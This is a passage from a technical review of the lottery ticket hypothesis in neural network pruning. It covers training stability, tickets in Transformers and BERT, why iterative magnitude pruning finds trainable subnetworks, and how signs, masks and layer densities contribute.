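The link therefore covers much, but not all, of the range in which finding a matching subnetwork is nontrivial. The table also helps explain the earlier VGG-16 result from Liu, Sun and colleagues, who kept 20% of the convolutional weights. At the standard learning rate, almost any mask that keeps this many weights is probably good enough, so using the original weights could give little advantage.

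Stability doesn't guarantee that a subnetwork matches the full network's accuracy either. The clearest exception is MNIST. When Frankle and colleagues gave the digit network a random mask or new initial weights, the error along the line rose only slightly, but the subnetworks reached only 96.7% and 97.5% accuracy, against 98.3% for the full network. When ResNet-20 kept less than 13.4% of its weights, error still dropped once the subnetwork became stable, but never to the full network's level. At the low learning rate, the ResNet-20 and VGG-16 subnetworks stayed stable but stopped matching the full networks when rewound to the latest steps tested.

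The experiments support a correlation between instability and lower accuracy, but only in image classifiers pruned heavily by magnitude. This correlation predicts the known successes and failures well, which no earlier account did. It doesn't show that instability lowers accuracy, because a lower learning rate, warmup and later rewinding all change other things about training. A common cause seems at least as likely. The unstable subnetworks of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 could not fully fit even their training data, while the stable ones reached zero training error. Perhaps a sparse network at random initialisation is hard to optimise with large steps, so it reaches a worse solution, and a different one in each run.

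### Why training becomes stable

Instability analysis gives the two copies different noise at every step after the split, so it cannot separate the effect of the noise from the network's sensitivity to it. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained a network to some step, copied it, and made one small change to the weights of one copy. They then trained both copies on the same images in the same order with the same augmentation, so any barrier at the end had to come from that single change.

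For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, changing one weight at initialisation was enough to produce a barrier. Changes of the same size made 0.5% of the way through training produced much lower barriers. Halfway through, only very large changes, about 10% of the scale of the initial weights, had any effect. Ordinary training is therefore unstable at the start even without continuing noise, and it becomes more stable because the state of the network changes. The direction of the change to the weights hardly mattered at initialisation but did matter later.

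The paper's name comes from chaos theory, but Kwok and colleagues found that neither the distance between the copies nor the barrier grew exponentially, as small differences do in a simple chaotic system. They also tested whether the copies differed only in the order of their neurons. Aligning the neurons didn't lower the barriers at all, so the copies had probably learned different functions, although a better alignment method might give a different result.

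Longer warmup, larger batches and a wider, shallower network all increased stability, while Adam and weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) reduced it. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) likewise reports that large batches and small learning rates counteract SGD noise. So the adjustments that make tickets findable also make full networks less sensitive, but they don't remove the sensitivity. Even the wide, shallow network with ten times the usual warmup had barriers after a change at initialisation.

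These results don't show what happens inside the network in those first few hundred steps. One guess is that training enters a convex region of the loss, where the line between any two good points stays low. Yunis found that the ends of several runs from a shared start do eventually surround such a region, in the sense that blends of all of them also have low loss. But simple measures of convexity showed no obvious change at the point where stability begins, so if the runs enter a convex region then, the transition is hard to detect.

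*Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* offers a different kind of explanation. Loss can stay low all along a path while its curvature rises in the middle, and SGD noise tends to push a network away from sharply curved places. This creates an "entropic" barrier that keeps training in one region even when a low-loss path leads out of it. In the experiments, these barriers became relatively more important late in training, so they better explain why copies stay in a region than how an early step selects it. The question was still open in late 2026, when *Flat oceans* included a preliminary study, using small MNIST networks, of whether copies stay close because they share one very large flat region. No account yet predicts from the architecture and data that ResNet-20 should become stable at 3% of training and ResNet-50 at 20%.

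### Transformers and language models

The failure to find tickets in a Transformer was partly due to method. In *Playing the lottery with rewards and multiple languages*, Yu, Edunov and colleagues (2019) point out that Gale and colleagues had used neither repeated pruning nor rewinding. With both, a translation Transformer of 210 million weights, pruned to a third of its weights, kept 99% of its performance, scoring 28.9 BLEU (a measure of overlap with human translations) against 29.2 for the full model. Repeated pruning contributed more than rewinding. In a smaller language model of an older, recurrent type, leaving out rewinding hurt performance only slightly.

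Yu and colleagues count a ticket as a success if it beats a random subnetwork of the same size, which is a looser standard than matching. Their best Transformer fell just short of matching.

Brix, Bahar and Ney (2020), in *Successfully Applying the Stabilized Lottery Ticket Hypothesis to the Transformer Architecture*, compared the two starting points on English-to-German translation, using a Transformer with 60 million weights. They rewound to the point 5% of the way through training. They also tested ordinary gradual pruning, which needs only one training run. The full model scored 26.8 BLEU.

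| Weights remaining | Reset to initialisation | Rewound to 5% of training | Gradual pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25.4 | 26.6 | 26.4 |
| 20% | 23.2 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| 10% | 20.9 | 21.7 | 22.9 |
| 5% | 18.1 | 17.4 | 20.2 |

Rewinding helped until very few weights remained. The exact step wasn't critical, since rewinding to 2.5% or 7.5% of the way through training gave similar results. As a way to compress the model, though, rewinding was no better than gradual pruning when 20% of the weights remained, and worse when fewer did.

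Most language models are now pretrained on a large body of text before being adapted to a task, which suggests using the pretrained weights as the starting point. Chen, Frankle and colleagues (2020), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Pre-trained BERT Networks*, did so with BERT, a 110-million-weight model trained to fill in hidden words. They found matching subnetworks for ten language tasks and for the pretraining task itself, with 10% to 60% of the weights remaining. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, a subnetwork with 30% of the weights scored 82.6%, against 82.4% for the full model. A random mask of the same size scored 67.5%, and the subnetwork's mask with random weights scored 61.0%.

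BERT reached the 10% figure on two tasks. On one of them, WNLI, the full model scored only 54.9% and a random mask scored 53.5%, so there was little performance to preserve. On the other, which involves judging whether two questions mean the same thing, the ticket scored 90.0% and a random mask scored 76.3%.

Rewinding to a later step of fine-tuning (the further training on each task) brought no notable gain, and on one small task it lowered the score by about four points. This suggests that pretraining has already done what the first few hundred training steps do for ResNet-20. However, pretrained models aren't reliably stable. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT models from checkpoints saved at different stages of pretraining. On two tasks, QNLI and RTE, the checkpoint with the most pretraining had the highest barriers. OLMo, a larger language model, also became less stable with longer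 pretraining when they fine-tuned it on maths problems.

Chen and colleagues had found matching subnetworks for QNLI with 30% of the weights and for RTE with 40%. This doesn't directly contradict the stability account, because Kwok and colleagues perturbed full models, which can be accurate without being stable. Testing the account in BERT would require measuring the barriers between pruned copies.

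Pretraining also makes some masks reusable. The mask that Chen and colleagues found on the pretraining task, which kept 30% of the weights, worked on every other task at least as well as a mask of the same size found on that task. Masks found on the other tasks mostly did not transfer. One search on the pretraining task could therefore serve many tasks, which could justify the computation it takes. *Learning to Win Lottery Tickets in BERT Transfer via Task-agnostic Mask Training* (2022) presents a method meant to improve the transfer further.

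The kind of pruning matters here too. Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020), in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, removed whole components of BERT instead of single weights, and found that even the worst subnetworks remained highly trainable. This resembles the result of pruning whole filters from image classifiers, where the original weights had made no difference.

*The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) extends the idea to reinforcement learning, in which a language model learns from rewards for its answers. It argues that random sparse subnetworks are sufficient when the rewards come from answers that can be checked automatically. If so, a model at that stage is like a ResNet-20 with more than 80% of its weights, in that both have subnetworks that train well and can be found without a search.

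## How repeated pruning finds a trainable subnetwork

Iterative magnitude pruning takes a mask from the end of training and applies it to weights from near the beginning. Paul, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, ask four questions about why this works:

1. What does the mask add to the early weights?
2. How does training make use of it?
3. Why does pruning have to be gradual?
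4. Why does retraining make further pruning possible?

Which weights the mask removes must matter, because removing the weights that are smallest early in training, or random ones, leads to higher error after training. In Frankle and Carbin's digit-recognition network, removing the smallest initial weights worked even worse than keeping a ticket's mask and reinitialising the remaining weights.

### A subspace that still meets the low-error region

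A mask holds some weights at zero, so it confines training to a subspace of the weight space. In a network with three weights, the mask (1, 1, 0) leaves only the plane on which the third weight is zero. In ResNet-20, a mask that keeps 10% of the weights confines training to a subspace with about 27,400 of the original 274,000 dimensions. Each round of pruning sets more weights to zero, which leaves a smaller subspace inside the previous one.

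Paul and colleagues then define a region around the current solution. A weight setting belongs to the region if its error is no more than one standard deviation above the solution's and the straight line between the two has no barrier. The standard deviation is that of the error across independent runs. They hypothesize that a round of pruning gives a matching subnetwork if and only if the new subspace still intersects this region.

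The idea is easiest to see with two weights, x and y. Suppose the loss is

10(x + y − 1)² + 0.1(x − y − 0.6)²

This loss surface is a long, narrow valley with its lowest point at x = 0.8 and y = 0.2. We count any loss up to 0.05 as good. Magnitude pruning sets y, the smaller weight, to zero, which raises the loss to 0.40, outside the good region. But the line y = 0 still crosses that region, and retraining moves x to about 1, where the loss is 0.016. If we removed x instead, retraining could not make the network good again, because the lowest loss on the line x = 0 is 0.25.

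Paul and colleagues tested the hypothesis on three networks, removing 20% of the surviving weights per round and repeating each experiment four times.

| | ResNet-20 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
| Training steps | 62,400 | 78,125 | 15,970 |
| Rewinding steps tested | 0, 250, 2,000 | 0, 400, 3,200 | 0, 1,250, 5,000 |
| Step that gave sparse matching subnetworks | 2,000 | 3,200 | 5,000 |

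Rewinding ResNet-20 and ResNet-50 to the earlier steps produced solutions in successive rounds that neither matched the full network's accuracy nor had a barrier-free line between them. With rewinding to the latest step, successive solutions matched and were linearly connected, until both properties failed at the same sparsity. For ResNet-50, that step was almost a third of the way through an accelerated training run, so the rewound weights did not come from near the start of training.

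Two-dimensional slices of the error surface show the same sequence as the toy example. In the first rounds, pruning leaves the network inside the region. In later rounds, pruning pushes it out and retraining brings it back. Eventually, the network stays outside even after retraining and no longer matches the full network's accuracy.

The pattern of connected solutions has two exceptions. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, a small barrier separates the full network from the first pruned one. Paul and colleagues attribute this to the full network not yet being stable at the rewinding step. The barrier does no harm, because a network with 80% of its weights has many other good solutions. On ImageNet, there is also a barrier between the earliest and last matching solutions, although each is linearly connected to the next. The path through these solutions therefore bends, and on CIFAR-100 it bends even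 more.

The "only if" half of the hypothesis has weaker support. When matching failed, the experiments showed only that SGD had ended up outside the region. The subspace might still intersect the region at a point that a better search would have found.

Yunis gives a different description of what magnitude pruning keeps, based on each layer's top singular vectors, the directions along which the layer amplifies its input most. Magnitude pruning preserves many more of these vectors than random pruning does at the same sparsity. In the early layers of the magnitude-pruned network, they also change during training much as they do in the unpruned network.

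In *No Free Prune*, Kumar, Luo and Sellke (2024) offer a theory of why such masks are hard to find without training. They define a network's effective parameter count as roughly the number of weights kept plus the mutual information between the mask and the training data (how many bits each reveals about the other). A mask that keeps 5% of n weights can hold up to 0.29n bits, almost six times the number of surviving weights. A mask learned from the data can therefore add many effective parameters, while one chosen without the data adds none. They prove that a network needs many effective parameters to fit noisy data with a smooth function. However, they assume that masks from iterative pruning contain a lot of information about the data, and they could only approximate the amount in experiments.

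### No barrier in error, but a barrier in loss

Saleem, Ahuja and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis and Iterative Magnitude Pruning*, seem to contradict the main finding. They too pruned ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 by 20% per round and rewound it to step 2,000. But they measured training loss, not test error as Paul and colleagues had, and found a clear barrier between each pair of successive solutions.

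Both results can be true of the same networks. Suppose two solutions give the correct label a probability of 0.99 on every training image, and the network halfway between them gives it 0.9. The training loss rises from 0.01 to 0.105, while the training error stays at zero.

On test data, even the loss may not rise. Suppose both solutions label 92% of the test images correctly with the same confidence as before, and give the correct label a probability of only 0.01 on the other 8%. If the halfway network is also less confident in its mistakes, it might give the correct label a probability of 0.05 on those images. The test loss then falls from 0.38 to 0.34, while the test error stays at 8%.

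Gadhikar, Nelaturu and Burkholz (2024), in *Cyclic Sparse Training*, observed a similar split when they trained a randomly pruned ResNet-20 over several cycles. Solutions from consecutive cycles often had no barrier between them in test loss but did have one in training loss.

Saleem and colleagues chose training loss because SGD acts on it. They argue that a barrier must exist, since otherwise SGD would have gone straight to the sparser solution in the earlier round. This doesn't follow, because a level path has no slope to move SGD along it.

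They propose that the sparser solution is hard to find in the larger space because the loss rises steeply around it in directions that pruning later removes. To test this, they compared the 100 largest curvatures at each solution. In the last round for ResNet-20, the sparser solution was about 40% sharper on average in the larger space. In the first round the difference was less than 3%, and for VGG-16 it was slightly reversed, so the explanation is convincing only for later rounds.

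The two studies agree more than their main claims suggest. Saleem and colleagues also found that all the rewound solutions lie in one connected sublevel set of the training loss, while a pruned network retrained from new random weights ends up outside it. The claim that no barrier separates successive solutions should be limited to test error.

### How training finds its way back

Pruning changes both the subspace the next run trains in and the point it starts from. In the four-weight example from the previous section, the weights at step k were 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.5, and the mask was (1, 0, 0, 1). Setting the middle two weights to zero moves the starting point by √(0.2² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.22. The next run will return to the old region if the new subspace intersects that region and the shift of 0.22 doesn't lead training to a different one.

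To test the second condition, Paul and colleagues shifted the rewound subnetwork in a random direction, by the same distance that pruning would move it. At the sparsities where pruning gave a connected, matching solution, the randomly shifted network also trained to a solution linearly connected to the original. This property is stronger than stability to SGD noise because the starting weights change too. The full network lacked this property at the rewinding step, where a random shift produced a much higher barrier than pruning did. Paul and colleagues do not explain this difference.

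If training returns to the old region, a ticket succeeds because it relearns a solution that a larger network has already found. Evci, Ioannou and colleagues (2020) had already argued this in *Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win*. They first checked whether tickets are simply easier to optimise by measuring gradient flow, the squared length of the gradient, which approximates how much the next step will lower the loss. Tickets started with gradient flow as poor as that of sparse networks with random weights, so initial gradient flow could not explain their success.

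They then compared trained tickets with the pruned network the mask came from. The table shows their results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet with 20% of the weights remaining. An ensemble combines the predictions of several networks and helps most when those networks make different mistakes.

| | Accuracy | Predictions that differ from the pruned network's | Gain from an ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|
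| Tickets | 75.7% | 9.4% | 0.5 points |
| Same mask, random starting weights | 71.2% | 20.3% | 2.9 points |
| Networks pruned from separate dense runs | 75.7% | 16.2% | 2.2 points |

The tickets were about as accurate as the networks from separate dense runs, but their predictions were much closer to those of the pruned network. The tickets were also linearly connected to the pruned network and more than five times closer to it in weight space than the networks with random starting weights were.

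This similarity could be a side effect of stable training. Maene, Li and Moens (2021), in *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning*, therefore tried to prevent relearning directly. They first made ResNet-20 stable by training it with large batches, which let them find tickets from the initial weights without rewinding to a later step. Then they added a penalty to the loss that grew with the squared cosine similarity between the current weights and every earlier solution. (Cosine similarity is 1 for weight vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.)

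When Maene and colleagues penalized similarity to earlier solutions, tickets did no better than the same kind of subnetwork with new random weights. Penalizing similarity to only the latest solution didn't work, because training went back to the one before it. They also rewarded similarity to earlier solutions in otherwise unstable training. This produced tickets again, though they performed worse than rewound ones.

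This is the best evidence that relearning causes tickets to succeed, but the control is weaker than it looks. The penalty did not hurt networks with new random weights, which suggests that it isn't harmful in itself. But those networks' solutions were nearly at right angles to one another even without the penalty, so it had little to change.

### How much a single round can remove

Paul and colleagues adapted earlier work on random subspaces into a theory of why pruning must be gradual. It starts from the fact that two flat spaces in D dimensions usually meet if their dimensions add up to at least D. In three dimensions, for example, a line usually meets a plane (1 + 2 = 3), but two lines usually miss each other (1 + 1 = 2).

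The low-loss region is not flat and endless, but we can treat it as having a fractional dimension. Near a minimum, the loss rises by approximately ½ Σ λᵢxᵢ², where xᵢ is the distance moved in direction i and λᵢ is the curvature in that direction. The points where it rises by at most ε form an ellipsoid with radii

rᵢ = √(2ε/λᵢ)

so the radius is long wherever the surface is flat. Suppose pruning moves the network a distance R from the minimum. Seen from there, each direction of the ellipsoid counts as rᵢ²/(R² + rᵢ²) of a dimension, which is nearly 1 if the radius is much longer than R and nearly 0 if it is much shorter. A random subspace of dimension d through the pruned network will then very probably meet the ellipsoid if

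d + Σ rᵢ²/(R² + rᵢ²) > D

Let D be the number of weights before the cut. Removing a fraction f of them leaves d = (1 − f)D, which gives the limit

f < (1/D) Σ rᵢ²/(R² + rᵢ²)

Suppose 30% of the directions are flat, with radii of 3R, and the rest are sharp, with radii of R/10. Each flat direction counts 0.9 and each sharp one about 0.01, so one round can remove up to 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.01, or about 28% of the weights. If the curvature of the flat directions were nine times higher, their radii would shrink to R and the limit would fall to about 16%. Removing more weights at once also increases R, which lowers the limit further.

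Paul and colleagues estimated the curvatures of trained networks and tried removing between 10% and 90% of the weights in one round. The theory was good at predicting the fraction at which random pruning would stop giving matching subnetworks. This limit fell from round to round because the minimum became sharper as the network became sparser.

Magnitude pruning sometimes worked slightly beyond the predicted limit. Paul and colleagues found that removing the smallest weights moves the network in a flatter direction than removing random ones, which the theory doesn't account for. Nobody has yet derived why small weights correspond to flatter directions. Saleem and colleagues conclude from their measurements that the smallest weights do not lie in the flattest directions. Those weights could still lie in directions that are flatter than average.

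One-shot pruning may also have a problem that this theory does not cover. Saleem and colleagues cut ResNet-20 to about 11% of its weights in one step, and the retrained network still lay in the same low-loss sublevel set as the iterative solutions. But it had lower accuracy and a sharper minimum than the iterative solution of the same size, so reaching that set is apparently not enough to guarantee the best result.

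The limit suggests removing more weights in early rounds, while the surface is still flat. Paul and colleagues tried removing the largest share of weights that kept the training loss low in each round, with a minimum of 20%. This brought ResNet-18 down to 9% of its weights in 7 rounds instead of 11, with no loss of accuracy, but it helped less on ImageNet. Gradual pruning may not require a full training run per round. *Finding Sparse Subnetworks in One Training Cycle via Progressive Magnitude-Based Pruning* (2026) reports higher accuracy from removing weights progressively within a single run.

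### What retraining does

*Comparing Rewinding and Fine-tuning in Neural Network Pruning* (Renda, Frankle and Carbin, 2020) compares the three common ways to retrain a pruned network, using the same number of retraining epochs, t, for each.

| | Starting weights | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Final trained values | Stays at its last, lowest value |
| Weight rewinding | Values from t epochs before the end | Repeats the last t epochs of the schedule |
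| Learning-rate rewinding | Final trained values | Repeats the last t epochs of the schedule |

Their ResNet-56, for example, trained for 182 epochs while its learning rate fell from 0.1 to 0.01 and then 0.001. Fine-tuning continues at 0.001. Learning-rate rewinding, when applied for the full 182 epochs, keeps the trained weights but returns the learning rate to 0.1.

Both kinds of rewinding beat fine-tuning whenever retraining lasted between 25% and 90% of the original training time. Learning-rate rewinding was at least as good as weight rewinding in every case. It pruned ResNet-50 to 17% of its weights with no loss of accuracy, which took eight rounds and a total of 810 epochs of training. Good pruning therefore doesn't require going back to early weights, though returning to a high learning rate seems to matter.

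Renda and colleagues did not investigate why rewinding works better than fine-tuning. Paul and colleagues suggest that retraining has to supply new small weights, because each round of pruning removes the smallest ones. Both kinds of rewinding produce many, but fine-tuning produces few, so after fine-tuning the next round has to remove larger weights. This increases R and makes the subspace more likely to miss the low-error region.

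The comparison is flawed because Paul and colleagues switched off weight decay for fine-tuning. Weight decay pulls weights towards zero, so its absence could explain part of the shortage of small weights. The results of Maene and colleagues also fit poorly with an explanation based on small weights. In their stable runs, few weights were near zero after ten rounds, yet pruning still found tickets. When training was only partly stable, switching off weight decay even kept accuracy high for more rounds.

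The retraining settings in much of this literature are also somewhat arbitrary. *Trainability Preserving Neural Pruning* (2022) cites several studies in which the learning rate strongly affected final accuracy, and *One Shot vs. Iterative* (2025) notes that nobody has rigorously studied how long retraining should last.

Repeated training may also help for reasons unrelated to pruning. Gadhikar and colleagues applied a fixed random mask to ResNet-20 before training, then repeated the learning-rate schedule as many times as iterative pruning would. The table compares this method's accuracy on CIFAR-10 with that of learning-rate rewinding.

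| Weights remaining | Iterative pruning with learning-rate rewinding | Fixed random mask, same number of training cycles |
|---|---|---|
| 41% | 92.0% | 92.2% |
| 21% | 91.7% | 90.5% |
| 5% | 89.1% | 85.7% |

When 41% of the weights remain, repeated training is enough to explain the accuracy of iterative pruning, but with fewer weights, networks with random masks are less accurate. Gadhikar and colleagues then gave the masks from iterative pruning new random weights. Even with repeated training, these networks did no better than ones with random masks. When the starting weights came from a few steps into the dense network's training, the same masks recovered the full accuracy of iterative pruning, and successive training cycles mostly stayed in one low-loss region. This supports Paul and colleagues' account that a mask is useful only if training starts where it can return to the low-loss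 region from the previous cycle.

The explanations of what the mask does, how training returns to the region, and what retraining contributes rest on measurements, mostly of image classifiers. Only the limit on how much each round can prune comes from a theory that predicts numbers. That theory's inputs include the curvature of an already trained network, so we cannot use it to predict from the architecture and data alone how few weights a network will need.

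## Which properties of a winning ticket matter

A ticket's mask determines how many weights each layer keeps and which positions they occupy, and each surviving weight starts with a sign and a magnitude. Frankle and Carbin's reinitialisation control changed the signs and magnitudes together, but later experiments changed each part of the ticket separately.

We can illustrate the options with the four-weight network from earlier, which had initial weights 0.2, 0.3, −0.1 and −0.4 and mask (1, 0, 0, 1). We assume all four weights belong to one layer.

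| Change to the ticket | Starting weights | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2, 0, 0, −0.4 | Everything |
| New magnitudes | 0.5, 0, 0, −0.1 | Mask and signs |
| New signs | −0.2, 0, 0, 0.4 | Mask and magnitudes |
| New weights | −0.3, 0, 0, −0.2 | Mask |
| Mask shuffled within the layer | 0, 0.3, −0.1, 0 | Number of weights in the layer |

### Signs in small networks

In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) replaced the initial values of the surviving weights in Frankle and Carbin's digit network and three small convolutional networks. They drew new values at random, shuffled the surviving initial values within each layer, or set every weight to +α or −α, where α is the standard deviation of the layer's initial weights. With random signs, none of these versions trained as well as the original ticket. All three did better when each weight kept its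 original sign, and the version with constant magnitudes then performed as well as the ticket.

Zhou and colleagues concluded that training can easily correct a weight's magnitude but has trouble moving it through zero. This would help explain why Frankle and Carbin's tickets tolerated so much noise. If weights and noise are both normally distributed, noise with half the spread of the weights flips only 15% of the signs. Noise with three times the spread flips 40%, still fewer than the 50% that a fresh draw would flip.

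*Training highly effective connectivities within neural networks with randomly initialized, fixed weights* (2020) also suggests that the signs of the weights matter. In similarly small networks, keeping the random initial magnitudes and learning only which signs to flip worked at least as well as ordinary training.

### Signs in larger networks

The result did not carry over directly to deeper networks. Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020), in *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training*, studied ResNet-20 subnetworks, which need rewinding, and combined the signs of the weights from one point in training with the magnitudes from another. Magnitudes from step 500 with the initial signs did substantially better than a full reset to initialisation, while signs from step 500 with the initial magnitudes did no better than the reset. At step 2,000 the two combinations performed about equally well,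 but neither matched the actual weights from that step.

These combinations might do harm simply because they move the weights, as random noise would. Frankle, Schwab and Morcos compared them with added noise and several kinds of shuffling, and larger movements generally led to lower accuracy (correlations of −0.67 at step 500 and −0.73 at step 2,000). But the combinations of signs and magnitudes fitted this pattern worst, because they all moved the weights about equally far and ended with quite different accuracies.

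The early steps of training also seem to give the weights information about the images. Training on random labels for up to ten epochs did not replace these steps. Training on a task that doesn't need the real labels, such as predicting how far an image is rotated, could roughly replace them, but it took about 32 times as long.

### Signs learned during training

Zhou and colleagues kept the signs from initialisation. Gadhikar and Burkholz (2024), in *Masks, Signs, and Learning Rate Rewinding*, asked what happens to signs that change during training. Learning-rate rewinding keeps these changes because it continues from the trained weights, while weight rewinding undoes any that happened after the training step it rewinds to.

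They showed why this could matter with a single ReLU neuron that has input weight w and output weight a. Its output is a × ReLU(wx), and the target is ReLU(x). The weights start with equal magnitudes, and training with very small steps keeps them equal. The outcome then depends only on the initial signs:

- If w and a are both positive, the output is aw × ReLU(x), and training brings aw to 1, which is the correct solution.
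- If w is positive and a is negative, the output has the wrong sign. Training raises a and lowers w, so both approach zero together. At zero both gradients vanish, and learning stops.
- If w is negative, the neuron responds only to negative inputs, for which the target is zero. The best it can do is to output nothing, so both weights shrink to zero.

A random start therefore fails three times out of four. If the neuron also has several irrelevant inputs, their weights keep it responding to some positive values of x even when w is zero, so w can change from negative to positive, as long as a started out positive. Pruning then removes the irrelevant inputs. Weight rewinding makes w negative again, so the failure rate stays at 3/4. Learning-rate rewinding keeps the new sign, which lowers the failure rate to 1/2.

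Real networks have many neurons and are trained with larger steps, so these odds don't apply to them. But Gadhikar and Burkholz found a similar pattern on standard image tasks. Learning-rate rewinding flipped more signs than weight rewinding, mostly in early rounds when many weights remained, and it recovered better when they disturbed the signs. It was also better at training networks with random masks.

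The clearest measurements are for ResNet-50 on ImageNet with 10% of its weights kept. In *Sign-In to the Lottery* (2025), Gadhikar, Jacobs and colleagues took masks from three methods that use information from the dense network. AC/DC alternates between dense and sparse training, STR gradually raises a pruning threshold, and RiGL keeps changing which weights are active, using the gradients of all the weights. They then retrained the network with each mask from different starting weights.

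| Starting weights for the learned mask | AC/DC | RiGL | STR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned signs, random magnitudes | 74.88% | 73.74% | 73.77% |
| Signs from epoch 10, random magnitudes | 73.97% | 73.32% | 71.70% |
| Learned magnitudes, random signs | 70.94% | 72.40% | 68.35% |
| Random signs and magnitudes | 70.60% | 71.89% | 68.38% |
| *Original method, for comparison* | 74.68% | 73.75% | 73.65% |

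The learned signs were enough to recover each method's full accuracy, an improvement of 1.9 to 5.4 points over random weights. The learned magnitudes added at most half a point.

However, about half of these signs had flipped from their initial values by the end of training, most of them within the first ten epochs, so the final signs matched the initial ones about as often as chance would predict. At this scale, the sparse networks are trainable because of dense training, not a lucky initialization, so they are not winning tickets in the original sense.

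*Find A Winning Sign* (Oh, Baik and Lee, 2025) offers a reason why signs had seemed insufficient in ResNet-20. Most modern image classifiers contain normalisation layers, which bring each channel's values to a standard range, then multiply them by a learned scale and add a learned shift. The scales start at 1 and nearly always stay positive, so their signs carry almost no information. Keeping only signs therefore loses what these layers have learned.

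Oh and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100 with subnetworks from learning-rate rewinding that kept about 9% of their weights. The learned signs barely helped when all the magnitudes were random. When the normalisation layers kept their trained values, the same signs brought accuracy close to the original subnetwork's, and the new solution was linearly connected to the original one.

They then changed the pruning procedure so that the signs would not depend on trained normalisation values. Their method, AWS, repeatedly blends those values with the initial ones in random proportions during training. The table gives results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where the full network reached 75.26% accuracy.

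| | 27% of weights | 14% of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Learning-rate rewinding | 75.11% | 74.58% |
| Its mask and signs, random magnitudes | 73.20% | 71.94% |
| AWS | 74.48% | 73.63% |
| Its mask and signs, random magnitudes | 74.65% | 73.65% |

With AWS, a mask and a list of signs are enough to make any random initialisation train about as well as the pruned network they came from, but still at least 0.6 points below the full network. Ordinary signs fail here, which is hard to reconcile with the *Sign-In* results, where keeping only the signs did not reduce accuracy even with only 10% of the weights left. The two papers used different pruning methods and training settings, and nobody has tested which of these explains the discrepancy.

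### Layer density and exact positions

Shuffling a mask within each layer preserves only the layer's density (the share of its weights that survive). Shuffling across the whole network destroys the layer densities too. *One ticket to win them all* (Morcos, Paganini and colleagues, 2019) compared both kinds of shuffled mask with the original tickets on CIFAR-10. The tickets did best, masks shuffled within layers did somewhat worse, and masks shuffled across the network did far worse. Small layers partly explain why shuffling across the network does so much damage. If 99% of the weights are pruned, such a mask would leave about 18 of the 1,792 parameters in the first layer of the paper's VGG19, whereas magnitude pruning across the whole network mostly spares this layer.

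Some pruning methods contribute only layer density, the fraction of weights kept in each layer. In *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) tested four methods that choose a mask before any training. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest initial weights. SNIP removes the weights whose product with their gradient is smallest, GraSP tries to preserve gradient flow, and SynFlow scores the paths through each weight without using any data.

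For all four methods of pruning at initialisation, shuffling the mask within each layer or drawing new starting weights left accuracy unchanged or improved it. Masks found after training lost accuracy under both changes. GraSP did equally well when Frankle and colleagues kept the weights it ranked as worst. Magnitude pruning at initialisation works only because standard initialisations give each layer a different spread of weights. When every layer had the same spread, magnitude pruning was no better than random pruning.

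So the reasons these methods give for choosing particular weights before training don't explain their results. The problem is partly the timing, since three of the four methods became more accurate, and more sensitive to shuffling, when applied later in training.

Even for masks found after training, the positions of the remaining weights can matter surprisingly little. In *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Kuhn, Weyrauch and colleagues (2026) pruned three image classifiers on CIFAR-10 over 20 rounds, until about 1.2% of the weights remained. They used ordinary networks and Bayesian ones, which store a mean and a standard deviation for each weight so that repeated predictions show how uncertain the network is.

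In ResNet-18 and VGG-11, shuffling the ticket's mask within layers or giving the mask new weights worked nearly as well as the ticket itself. Giving every layer the same density removed the advantage completely. In ViT-tiny, a small Transformer for images, the ticket did far better than every altered version, so it needed both its mask and its weights. Kuhn and colleagues suggest that convolutional layers already have a structure suited to images, while a Transformer has to learn it. The ticket did best in every case, but the small differences are uncertain because the error bars reflect repeated predictions, not repeated training runs.

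The exact mask seems to matter only when few weights remain and the starting weights carry information that fits those positions. The ImageNet results are consistent with this. With random starting weights, the three learned masks reached between 68.4% and 71.9% accuracy, while a random mask that kept 10% of the weights reached 71.6%. The digit network is an exception because its mask selects the pixels where the digits are.

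The value given to pruned weights can matter too. Zhou and colleagues found that small networks did worse with the pruned weights frozen at their initial values than with them set to zero, except at high levels of pruning. Most of those weights had been moving towards zero during training, so setting them to zero completes a change that training had begun. Consistent with this, when they set to zero only the pruned weights that had moved towards it and froze the rest at their initial values, the networks did as well as with ordinary pruning when many weights remained, and better when few did.

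### Using a ticket on another task

If a ticket contains information from training, that information may be specific to one data set. Morcos and colleagues tested this with VGG19 and ResNet-50 on six image data sets, ranging from small pictures of clothing to ImageNet and Places365, a large set of scenes. They found a ticket on one data set, gave its output layer new random weights, and trained it on another.

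Tickets from ImageNet and Places365 did well on every dataset tested, often nearly as well as tickets found on the target dataset. Tickets from small datasets transferred less well. CIFAR-100 tickets transferred better than CIFAR-10 tickets although both datasets have 50,000 training images, so the number of classes mattered as well as the number of images. VGG19 tickets also mostly transferred between the SGD and Adam optimisers, but tickets moved from SGD to Adam did worse than random ones when few weights were pruned.

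This is good evidence that tickets are not tied to one data set, but weaker evidence that their initialisations are lucky. The starting weights came from the end of epoch 1, or epoch 3 for the two large data sets, so they already reflected some training on images. The random networks used for comparison also had masks shuffled across all layers, which did not preserve the tickets' layer densities. Some of the tickets' advantage may come from those densities, which could suit many image tasks.

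### A toy model with visible features

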